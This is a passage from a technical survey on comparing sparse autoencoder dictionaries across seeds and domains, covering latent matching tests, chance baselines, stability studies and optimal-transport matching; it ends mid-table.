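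For each pair, Li removed the first latent from the whole image, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, δ. Li then put the latent back, removed its match instead and recorded the new change, δ′. The output error compares them over 500 images that played no part in training:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if ε = 1 + R² − 2Rs is at most 0.25, where R is the size of the second change divided by the size of the first and s is their causal similarity. A second change in the same direction as the first but half its size just passes. Causal similarity does not depend on size, so that pair would have a perfect score on it.

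| Setting | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Share | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

"Both cosines" here means the cosine between the decoder directions and the cosine between the encoder weights. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but at layer 6 two in five of the pairs with both above 0.7 failed. Li chose the 0.25 limit before measuring these settings. A different limit changes the shares (the last setting has 61% at 0.1 and 75% at 0.5) but not their order. Replacing the first latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE, instead of a single latent, raised the passes only from 304 to 345 at layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 in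 the last setting.

Pairs almost never passed by chance. Li matched the sampled latents to latents in SAEs whose decoder directions were left at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. But these SAEs also had two to five times as many latents active at once and reconstructed activations less accurately, so their directions were not the only difference from the trained SAEs. Another control avoided this problem by keeping the trained SAEs and shuffling the matches among the sampled latents, and none of its 4,608 pairs passed. SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations produced one pass in 5,120 pairs.

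Li also made a copy of each SAE that kept every latent's decoder direction but moved the firing rules to different latents. Each latent therefore had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its counterpart, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

The range from 12% to 70% is hard to interpret because layer, width and density all changed together. The SAEs at layer 6 used 552 latents on a typical patch, while those in the last setting used 76. Within each setting, the SAEs were trained on the same images. Domain dictionaries of a language model differ in training text as well as seed, which would probably lower the percentage, but nobody seems to have run the test on them.

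### How close the directions have to be

The same error can be worked out at the layer where the latents act, without running any later layer. On a single token, two latents with directions of length 1 add $f_j d_j$ and $f_k d_k$, and the squared distance between these is $f_j^2 + f_k^2 - 2 f_j f_k c$. Summing over tokens and dividing by the sum of $f_j^2$ gives what Li calls the layer error:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

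Here r is the matching latent's overall strength divided by the first latent's. If the two are equally strong, r is 1 and the error is 2 − 2cρ, which is at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.875.

| Decoder cosine (c) | Co-activation (ρ) | Strength ratio (r) | Layer error | Within 0.25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.46 | No |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.18 | Yes |
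| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Just |

The first row shows the customary threshold. Two latents with a cosine of 0.7 fail even if they fire identically. Adjusting their strengths doesn't help, because even the best ratio, r = cρ, gives an error of 1 − (cρ)², or 0.51.

Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 because it separated the high and low clusters in their matched cosines. This is sensible for counting latents that have *some* counterpart in another dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also uses 0.7 to remove duplicates from a pool of latents, which does little harm because the pool is only a starting point for training new SAEs. If the dictionary isn't retrained, dropping a latent because its cosine with another is 0.7 would lose at least half of its squared contribution.

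The layer error predicts the result of the output test well. It was wrong on 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li devised it after seeing the results, but it did about as well on new images and on a second sample of latents. A rule that used only the two cosines was also fairly accurate, with 57 to 86 pairs wrong, but it required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. Directions can therefore be quite informative if the threshold is much higher than usual.

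Screening by layer error can still accept latents that affect the output differently. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select it, so later layers must have amplified a small difference. For a merged dictionary, it seems reasonable to screen candidates by layer error and save the output test for latents whose effects matter to the audit. The dictionary keeps a duplicate if the screen wrongly rejects a pair, and loses a latent that was doing something else if it wrongly accepts one.

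### Latents from different domains

Li's SAEs all ran on the same images, but dictionaries from different domains need a shared evaluation corpus, a fixed set of texts on which every dictionary runs. These are the texts recommended for setting aside in the previous section. Without them, co-activation may be undefined. If a legal latent never fires on medical text, its average squared strength there is zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

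The mixture of texts in that corpus affects the score. Suppose that both negation latents fire at strength 1. On medical text, the medical latent fires on 100 tokens in some sample and the legal latent on 20 of those. On legal text, the legal latent fires on 100 and the medical latent on 80 of those. With equal amounts of each kind of text, the two fire together on 100 tokens, while the medical latent fires on 180 and the legal one on 120:

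$$\rho = \frac{100}{\sqrt{180 \times 120}} \approx 0.68$$

The same two latents score 0.50 on a corpus with nine parts medical text to one part legal, and 0.85 when the proportions are reversed. A co-activation score therefore means little without a description of the corpus. It also helps to give the score for each domain, which here would be 0.45 on medical text and 0.89 on legal text. The gap suggests that the legal latent misses most medical negation, which the pooled score does not show.

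Suvorikova and colleagues measured such an effect on five dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories. Without retraining, the average disagreement between the dictionaries was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. (Their measure combines co-activation with a transport plan, which a later section explains.) The effect may not be general, because in three larger models, with ten seeds each, the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. However, children's stories about families and animals are much more alike than contracts and clinical notes are.

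Pooling medical and legal text will not always show whether two latents are the same feature. For example, the two negation latents in the earlier table score 0 on any mixture of purely medical and purely legal tokens. Text that belongs to both domains can be more informative. If a negligence judgment quotes a doctor's note that the patient "denies chest pain", both latents might fire, which would suggest that each covers more than its own domain.

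Causal tests also need the shared corpus, because a latent's effect can depend on the text it is tested on. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) builds on earlier findings that steering with the same latent has different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that a gender latent's function may change when the model processes text in which gender no longer correlates with profession. Comparing the medical latent's effect on clinical notes with the legal latent's effect on contracts would mix up differences between the latents with differences between the texts.

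### What unrelated latents would score

A cosine of 0.3 can be close to chance or far above it. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Matching, however, picks the best of many candidates. For the best of m random directions, the expected cosine can be as high as roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

With 16,384 random candidates, the best-match cosine expected by chance is about 0.39 in 128 dimensions and 0.07 in 4,096. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated the chance level exactly for a small 128-dimensional model. Its SAEs had an average best-match cosine of 0.73 across seeds, only 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries. In Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, trained SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*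 describes SAEs trained with little compute whose reconstruction appeared to have converged while their decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance.

Co-activation needs a different baseline because strengths are never negative. If two unrelated latents fire independently at constant strength, on shares $p_j$ and $p_k$ of all tokens, their co-activation is $\sqrt{p_j p_k}$. This chance score is 0.6 when each latent fires on 60% of tokens, and 0.001 when each fires on one token in a thousand. A single threshold for all latents would therefore be too easy to pass for those that fire often.

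The baseline should also repeat every step of the real matching, as it does in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026). Matching by direction alone can pair latents that are active at unrelated times, so the paper's procedure first finds latents with similar directions and then selects among them by how well their activity over time agrees. The random baseline applies the same second step to the same number of randomly drawn candidates. Matched latents had a mean decoder cosine of 0.724, compared with 0.034 for the baseline.

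Random directions are the wrong baseline for dictionaries that share a starting point. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, close to the 0.90 of fully trained ones. If two of them started from the same values and then moved in unrelated ways, corresponding latents would have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 without having learned anything in common. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about Gemma Scope, whose makers told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Domain dictionaries fine-tuned from a common base have a milder form of the problem, since the base has already learned something. A high cosine between their latents still partly reflects the shared starting point, so for these dictionaries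 co-activation on the shared corpus is better evidence.

### Why explanations can agree when latents differ

Latents with a higher decoder cosine have more similar explanations, to some extent. Song and colleagues matched the latents of two SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M, grouped the pairs by cosine and had a language model rate how similar the explanations were for 20 pairs from each group. The average rating rose from 1.7 out of 10 for cosines around 0.1 to 8.3 for cosines between 0.58 and 1. But that top group contains 83% of all the pairs and covers a wide range, so we can't tell from the ratings whether explanations distinguish a cosine of 0.7 from one of 0.96, which is what matters for merging.

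Short descriptions are probably too coarse to show whether two latents are the same feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 hand-labelled latents and finds only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applies to 101 latents, some in different layers. *SAEExplainer* looks for latents that have distant directions but similar explanations, and its method produces fewer of them than the two methods it compares against. How often different latents get similar explanations therefore depends partly on who or what writes the explanations.

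Most explanations also describe when a latent fires but not what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a latent can change where the model directs its attention without corresponding to any recognisable word in the text or the output. Two latents could fire on the same plural nouns while one affects the next word and the other affects where the model directs its attention at later tokens. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores explanations on how well they predict when a latent fires and how well they describe its effect on the output, before and after refinement. The refined explanations for the earliest layer tested were the best at predicting when latents fired, with a score of 0.96. Their score for describing effects on the output was about 0.7, up from 0.23 before refinement, so effects can be explained, but doing so well took an extra refinement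 step.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the procedure for writing and scoring explanations, and also found that the scores don't reliably reflect stable properties of the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores look similar for trained models and for models with random weights. Good scores for both explanations are therefore weak evidence that either latent captures something the model learned, and even weaker evidence that both capture the same thing.

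One pair of latents that Paulo and Belrose list shows that similar explanations do not guarantee a close match. One latent's explanation describes percent symbols that mark proportions or rates, and the other's describes a percentage symbol that denotes a proportion. Both explanations predicted firing almost perfectly, with scores of 0.95 and 0.97, but the latents' alignment was 0.75. If that was also the cosine between their decoder directions, the layer error would be at least 0.44 even if they fired on exactly the same tokens, which is well over Li's limit.

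## How much dictionaries differ through training alone

A medical dictionary and a legal one would differ even if their domains had no effect, because SAE training starts from random weights. The baseline for comparing domains is therefore the overlap between two dictionaries trained on the same domain. In several experiments on ordinary text, two such dictionaries shared fewer than half of their latents.

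### Two runs on the same text

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one feedforward block of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed. They then paired the latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this definition, the dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. The 30% mentioned earlier comes from two dictionaries for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each.

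Paulo and Belrose trained Pythia dictionaries with nine seeds and found that about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in any other run, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all eight. The chance of reappearing must therefore vary a great deal from latent to latent. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero.

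Some of the latents without a counterpart are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 87% accuracy where it fires. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary has an alignment of only 0.10 and fires on short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose their examples to show such contrasts, so this pair isn't typical. But both dictionaries were trained on the same text. If one had been trained on contracts and the other on clinical notes, an inspector would probably have concluded that the citation latent was missing from the second because medical text contains no case law.

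The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them fire on each token, and it rose with longer training. A baseline overlap measured on small dictionaries trained for a long time would therefore be too high for large ones trained briefly.

### How often a latent reappears

A single overlap figure doesn't tell an inspector which latents to trust. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated a separate probability for each latent. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For latent i in one of them, the estimated reappearance probability is

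$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a latent at decoder cosine} \ge 0.7}{95}$$

A latent counts as stable if this value is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

The average probability was about 0.75, so two of these dictionaries typically shared about 75% of their latents. This is far above the 42% for Pythia-160M, but the two studies define a match differently. Gerasimov and colleagues ignore the encoder weights and allow several latents to have the same partner. Requiring one-to-one pairs hardly changed their matches, so ignoring the encoder weights probably explains more of the gap, along with the differences in model, layer and width.

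The unstable share varies widely between settings. With 16,384 latents, it was between 0.5% and 4% at three layers of Gemma-2-2B but 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47% when the number of latents increased from 16,384 to 65,536. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for the GPT-2 dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%.

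Unstable latents matter less to the model's average performance. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and the unstable latents still had much less effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction. Descriptions of unstable latents also tend to concern spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of them and in 11% of the descriptions of stable latents, whereas "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. One unstable latent fires on words containing "br" followed by "o" or "on" in medical contexts, which an inspector could easily mistake for evidence of medical training. However, the effects on reconstruction and prediction are averages over web text, so a latent that fires on a handful of tokens can't change them much, even if it matters a great deal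 on those tokens, and an audit may be looking for that kind of latent.

As a control, dictionaries were trained in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few latents were stable and most were unstable over a wide range of cosine thresholds, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Checking whether latents reappear across runs therefore detects a failure that explanation scores miss. However, a latent can reappear in every run and still be misleading, for example because of absorption.

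### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent may fail to reappear because the new dictionary lacks that part of the activation space, or because the new dictionary divides the same part differently. Suppose one dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

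Each of the two dictionaries has three directions of length 1, and the highest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 2/3. The dictionaries therefore share no latents at a threshold of 0.7, even though both span the same three-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They took the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one dictionary and measured how much of another dictionary's unstable latents lay within them. If P projects onto those directions and the columns of X are the other dictionary's unstable latents, the share is

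$$\frac{\|PX\|^2}{\|X\|^2}$$

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. Directions from one seed captured the unstable latents of another seed almost as well as those of their own.

However, the shared space is large. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, sets of unstable latents occupied 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (roughly 450 to 500), compared with about 620 dimensions for stable sets of the same size. A random 450-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 59% of a random vector's squared length. We therefore learn much less about the model from finding that two dictionaries have their unstable latents in a common subspace than from finding the same latent in both.

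An experiment on artificial data shows how the instability could arise. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries recovered a similar subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

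When a medical latent has no legal counterpart, the inspector should also check whether a combination of legal latents covers its direction. If so, the two dictionaries may represent the same information in different ways.

### Can training make dictionaries more consistent?

Song and colleagues argue that low agreement between runs is partly a result of poor choices in training, and that researchers should report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their score is the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries with n latents each:

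$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left|\cos\big(d_j,\, d'_{\pi(j)}\big)\right|$$

Here π pairs each latent j in one dictionary with a distinct latent in the other. The best SAE design tested scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B.

An average cosine of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of latents match. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the score would be 0.8 but only half the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. This makes the result less of a contradiction to Paulo and Belrose than it first appears. The studies do disagree about which designs are consistent:

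| SAE design | Stable latents, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Unstable latents, GPT-2 (same study) | Explained variance, GPT-2 (same study) | Consistency score, Pythia-160M (Song and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 81% | 0.3% | 0.833 | 0.47 |
| JumpReLU (a learned firing threshold for each latent) | 62% | 3.4% | 0.884 | 0.49 |
| TopK (the k strongest latents on each token) | 52% | 9.8% | 0.892 | 0.82 |

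The GPT-2 rows compare dictionaries in which roughly 60 latents fire on each token. TopK dictionaries are the least stable in those rows but the most consistent on Pythia. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones.

Dead latents may explain the reversal. Song and colleagues report that many latents in their ReLU dictionaries rarely or never fired. These latents had low similarity across runs, which lowers the average over the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training loss that revives dead latents. The reversal may also come from how the studies chose settings, since Song and colleagues used whichever sparsity gave each design its highest consistency. Neither study tests these explanations. For now, an inspector can't rely on published rankings to pick a consistent design. The dictionaries in the table's most stable row also reconstruct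 activations worst.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that TopK dictionaries should converge under ideal conditions, and an experiment on artificial data supports it. TopK dictionaries matched the 16 true features with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU. But each data point contained exactly three features and the TopK dictionaries used exactly three latents, a match nobody could arrange for a real model. In another experiment, the dictionary had 160 latents for 80 true features. It recovered the features with a score of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77 because they used their spare latents differently. Runs can therefore agree poorly even when each has found all the features.

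Latents that fire more often also match more closely between dictionaries. In the Pythia dictionaries, matched latents that fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, and the most frequent ones reached 0.96. This suggests that domain training could make the latents for specialist terms more consistent. The medical term from earlier sections appears once per billion tokens of general text, which is below the range of the rarest group. In clinical notes it appears ten times per million tokens, and Pythia latents that fired about that often had an average cosine of 0.74. This is an extrapolation, because Song and colleagues did not test a change of domain.

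Agreement also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues found that strict matches rose from 2% to 29% as the data grew. After only 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings picked the same partner for 67% of latents, although the average decoder cosine was just 0.45. A small amount of training data may therefore be enough to identify a rough counterpart for most latents, long before the directions agree.

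Their figures may also be too high as a guide to independent runs. Two of their three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries (latent 2,782 with latent 2,782, for instance), which is very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures overlap between dictionaries with the same or different starting weights, counting a latent as matched if some latent in the other dictionary has a cosine above 0.9 with it. After about 200 million activations, the overlap had risen to 20% for dictionaries with different starting weights and fallen to 30% for two with the same starting weights but a different order of data, so the effect of a shared start was still visible.

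### What the training text changes

If the training text had no effect beyond these accidents, two dictionaries trained on different texts would overlap about as much as two trained on the same text with different seeds. The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared the effects of text, seed and other settings on dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It counted a latent as matched if its highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the other dictionary exceeded a fixed threshold.

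| What differs between the two dictionaries | Latents that match |
| --- | --- |
| Seed | 55–56% |
| SAE design | 43–60% |
| Sparsity | 33–56% |
| Text: the Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

The low figures for TinyStories are unsurprising, because it is a collection of simple synthetic children's stories and the other three are broad collections drawn largely from the web. The result for the Pile and RedPajama is more striking, because an inspector might treat them as interchangeable samples of general text. Their dictionaries overlapped only about half as much as dictionaries that differed only in seed, even though they shared a seed, which should have raised their overlap if it had any effect. The subject of the text therefore can't be the only thing that matters. Sources,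 formatting and the mixture of documents presumably matter too, and two collections of medical text could differ in the same ways.

The post covers only one small model and two seeds, and it gives the seed baseline only for OpenWebText and TinyStories. Its matching method also allows several latents to match the same partner, which can inflate the overlap.

Kissane and colleagues compared a dictionary trained on broad text with one trained on chat logs, and found that they differed in how well they captured refusal, a concept that matters to safety. The dictionary trained on broad text could not reconstruct the model's refusal direction from a few interpretable latents. Its most relevant latent was coarse, and adding that latent's direction to the activations changed the model's refusals less effectively than adding the refusal direction itself. The dictionary trained on chat logs had better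 latents for reconstructing the refusal direction. This kind of test doesn't require matching latents between dictionaries, because both are compared against the same target. But researchers must already know the target, so the test can't reveal how many unknown features depend on the training text.

The training text can also change how well two seeds agree. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs become unstable when their training text lies outside what the model has learned. They trained SAEs on text generated by the model itself and on other collections, using two seeds for each. For Pythia-2.8B, the two seeds shared 29% of their latents on self-generated text, 22% on two instruction collections and 13% on a third, FLAN. For Pythia-1.4B, they shared 61% on FLAN and 71% on each of the other datasets.

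The evidence for their explanation is mixed, since self-generated text generally did no better than web text on five other models. Agreement varied much more between models than between training texts, from 58% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model to about 10% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Cho and colleagues also lowered the learning rate for the larger models, so some of those dictionaries may have needed more training. Still, the results for Pythia-2.8B are a reason not to use one baseline for all domains, because two legal dictionaries might agree with each other half as often as two medical ones.

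### Comparing differences within and between domains

To separate the effect of a domain from the accidents of training, an inspector can train several dictionaries in each domain and compare two kinds of pair. Let $W_M$ be the average overlap between two medical dictionaries, $W_L$ the average between two legal ones, and B the average between a medical and a legal one. The loss of overlap that goes with the change of domain is

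$$\Delta = \frac{W_M + W_L}{2} - B$$

If there are five dictionaries per domain, and $W_M$ is 40%, $W_L$ is 34% and B is 25%, then Δ is 12 percentage points. On average, 75% of latents fail to match across the domains, but 63% fail to match even between dictionaries trained on the same domain.

Five dictionaries per domain give ten medical pairs, ten legal pairs and 25 mixed ones. These 45 pairs are not independent, because each dictionary belongs to nine of them. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the domain labels of whole dictionaries. Ten dictionaries can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so if the domain had no effect, the true grouping would have only a 1 in 126 chance of giving the largest Δ. With two dictionaries per domain there are only three groupings, and even the clearest possible result would come up by chance a third of the time. Two seeds are therefore enough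 for a rough baseline but not for this test. The test needs at least four dictionaries per domain, which allow 35 groupings, to give a result below the usual 5% level.

The inspector can use the same dictionaries to sort individual latents. For each medical latent, they compute the probability that it reappears in another medical dictionary and the probability that it reappears in a legal one.

| Reappears in medical dictionaries | Reappears in legal dictionaries | Likely reading |
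| --- | --- | --- |
| Often | Often | Common to both domains |
| Often | Rarely | Candidate for a medical latent |
| Rarely | Rarely | Unstable, so its absence from law means little |
| Rarely | Often | Probably chance, or a latent more typical of legal text |

Using few seeds would produce many false candidates. A latent might have an even chance of appearing in any dictionary, whatever the domain. With two dictionaries per domain, such a latent found in one medical dictionary has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing in the other medical dictionary and in neither legal one. If all 16,384 latents in the first dictionary were like this, about 2,000 would look specific to medicine. With five dictionaries per domain, the chance of appearing in all four other medical dictionaries and in no legal one is 1 in 512, so about 32 would look specific to medicine.

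The comparison is fair only if same-domain and mixed pairs differ in nothing except the domain, and this applies to the documents as well as to the training settings discussed earlier. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, gave all their runs the same data, so neither study's overlap figures include differences due to the sample of text. Two medical dictionaries trained on identical notes would have an advantage in overlap over a medical and a legal dictionary, which never see the same document. Training each medical dictionary on a different random sample of the medical text, and doing the same for law, would be better. In a small domain this means less text per dictionary, which lowers the overlap, so the mixed pairs should use samples of the same size.

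Starting weights can bias the result in the other direction. If the first medical and the first legal dictionary share a seed, they may match better than two medical dictionaries with different seeds, and Δ will be too small. The inspector can avoid this by giving every dictionary its own seed. Dictionaries fine-tuned from a common base all have the same starting weights, so their within-domain runs can differ only in their documents and the order of training. The comparison is still fair because the mixed pairs share the base too, but Δ then applies only to dictionaries made from that base.

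An inspector also has to choose what counts as a match. Li suggests that studies of seeds report both how many pairs pass the output test and how many have a high decoder cosine. An inspector could calculate Δ both ways. If the domains differ by cosine but not by the output test, the domain has probably changed how the dictionaries divide up the activations more than which effects on the model they capture.

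## Matching two dictionaries when features split or overlap

Before merging two dictionaries, an inspector has to turn thousands of similarity scores into a list of which latents correspond. Splitting makes this harder because a latent that splits has several narrower counterparts that each resemble it only in part, instead of one good counterpart or none.

### Three procedures on one example

Suppose an inspector runs two medical dictionaries on the same notes. The first has one latent for negation. The second has three narrower latents, for negated symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, which divide that latent's tokens among them and fire with the same strength as it does. The second also has one latent for measurements, while the first has separate latents for dosage and blood pressure. The table gives the co-activation of each pair, with each latent's energy (its average squared strength)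 in brackets.

| | Negated symptoms (5) | Negated diagnoses (3) | Negated treatments (2) | Measurements (10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation (10) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Dosage (6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Blood pressure (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

Suvorikova and colleagues show that when a latent splits in this way, its co-activation score with each part is the square root of the fraction of the latent's energy in that part. Negated symptoms account for half of the negation latent's energy, so the score for that pair is √0.5, or about 0.71.

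Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest entry in each row. It matches negation with negated symptoms, and both dosage and blood pressure with measurements. If the inspector keeps negation from the first pair and adds the two unmatched latents, the merged dictionary represents negated diagnoses and treatments twice. Taking the largest entry in each column as well recovers every link in this table, but it doesn't show how much of negation each part covers. A threshold makes the double counting worse. If negation had split into three equal parts, each would have a co-activation of 0.58, so with a threshold of 0.7 the inspector would find no match and count four features.

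One-to-one assignment chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity while using each latent at most once. The Hungarian algorithm finds this set without trying every combination. Here it matches negation with negated symptoms and dosage with measurements, for a total of 1.48. Blood pressure is then paired with one of the remaining negation latents, although the two never fire together. A similarity threshold would remove this pair, but blood pressure would then seem to be missing from the second dictionary, even though the measurements latent covers it.

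Paulo and Belrose compared these two procedures on dictionaries that differed only in random seed. For most latents, similarity to the matched latent was the same under both procedures, and the share of latents in common hardly changed. Splits are probably more common between dictionaries of different sizes or from different domains, so the choice of procedure should matter more there.

Optimal transport allows partial matches. It gives each dictionary a total mass of 1, divided among its latents in proportion to their energy, and finds the cheapest way to move the first dictionary's mass onto the second. Moving one unit of mass between latents with co-activation ρ costs 2(1 − ρ). The cheapest plan is:

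| | Negated symptoms (0.25) | Negated diagnoses (0.15) | Negated treatments (0.10) | Measurements (0.50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation (0.50) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dosage (0.30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Blood pressure (0.20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The negation feature's mass splits 50%, 30% and 20% among its three parts, and the measurements feature gets 60% of its mass from dosage and 40% from blood pressure. The total transport cost is about 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 2, even though both dictionaries contain the same information. The cost therefore includes differences in how they divide that information into features.

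Transport produces wrong matches when a feature is missing from one dictionary. Suppose the second dictionary's last latent fires only on dosages, with energy 6, so nothing covers blood pressure. The second dictionary's total energy falls from 20 to 16, and the shares of its negation latents rise to 31%, 19% and 12.5%. The first two of these can now absorb all the mass from negation. Because transport must also place all the mass from blood pressure, it sends 62.5% of that mass to negated treatments, and it sends none from negation there. The missing feature therefore creates a false match for blood pressure and removes a correct one for negation.

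Suvorikova and colleagues define a measure that detects one of them, the fraction of a latent's mass that goes to partners below a chosen cost. This fraction is zero for blood pressure. They also discuss unbalanced transport, which lets a latent send or receive more or less mass than it holds, with a penalty for the difference. That seems better suited to domain dictionaries, where many latents have no counterpart, although their experiments use the balanced version.

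### What a transport plan shows about real dictionaries

In practice, Suvorikova and colleagues add a term that spreads the mass out. If $a_j$ and $b_k$ are the latents' shares of energy and $c_{jk}$ is the cost of moving a unit of mass, the plan P minimizes

$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk} \;+\; \varepsilon \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\log\frac{P_{jk}}{a_j b_k}$$

with rows that sum to $a_j$ and columns that sum to $b_k$. The second term guarantees a single best plan that changes smoothly with the data, which they need for confidence intervals. It also blurs the matches. When they compared dictionaries of 64 latents with themselves, all the mass should have stayed where it was. At ε = 0.10, 99.8% did, but at 0.30 only 69% did. Between different dictionaries at 0.30, a typical latent's mass spread over the equivalent of 24 latents, compared with about six at 0.10. A plan with a large ε may still be useful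 for comparing whole dictionaries, but it is a poor guide to which latents correspond.

A transport plan can also reveal absorption that the other procedures miss. Suppose the first dictionary has a general latent for tokens starting with S, which fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens, ten of which are "short". It also has a "short" latent that fires at strength 1 on those ten. In the second dictionary, the general latent doesn't fire on "short", and a combined latent fires there at strength √2. The two general latents have a co-activation of 0.95, and the "short" latent and the combined latent have a co-activation of 1. Nearest neighbour and one-to-one assignment would both produce two excellent matches. The transport plan sends 10% of the first general latent's mass to the combined latent, which is the share of the general latent's energy that the combined latent has absorbed.

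Suvorikova and colleagues prove this result for the four latents in isolation, as ε approaches zero. In a full dictionary, other latents can take some of the same mass. The result also depends on measuring cost by co-activation. In one of their examples, costs based on causal similarity lead to a different plan, and the fraction no longer measures absorption.

The main experiment used five dictionaries for the tiny story model described earlier. In one pair, both latents respond most strongly to words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass goes to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. The second latent's share of energy must therefore be about 1.8 times as large. It may fire on more tokens, or about a third more strongly on the same ones, since energy grows with the square of strength. The percentages alone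 can't distinguish these two cases, which have different consequences for merging.

The 2.6% difference between topics mentioned earlier is a rise in average transport cost from 1.028 on stories about animals to 1.054 on stories about families. Other procedures give different answers for the same dictionaries:

| Measure | Animals | Families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one assignment: average co-activation | 0.570 | 0.570 |
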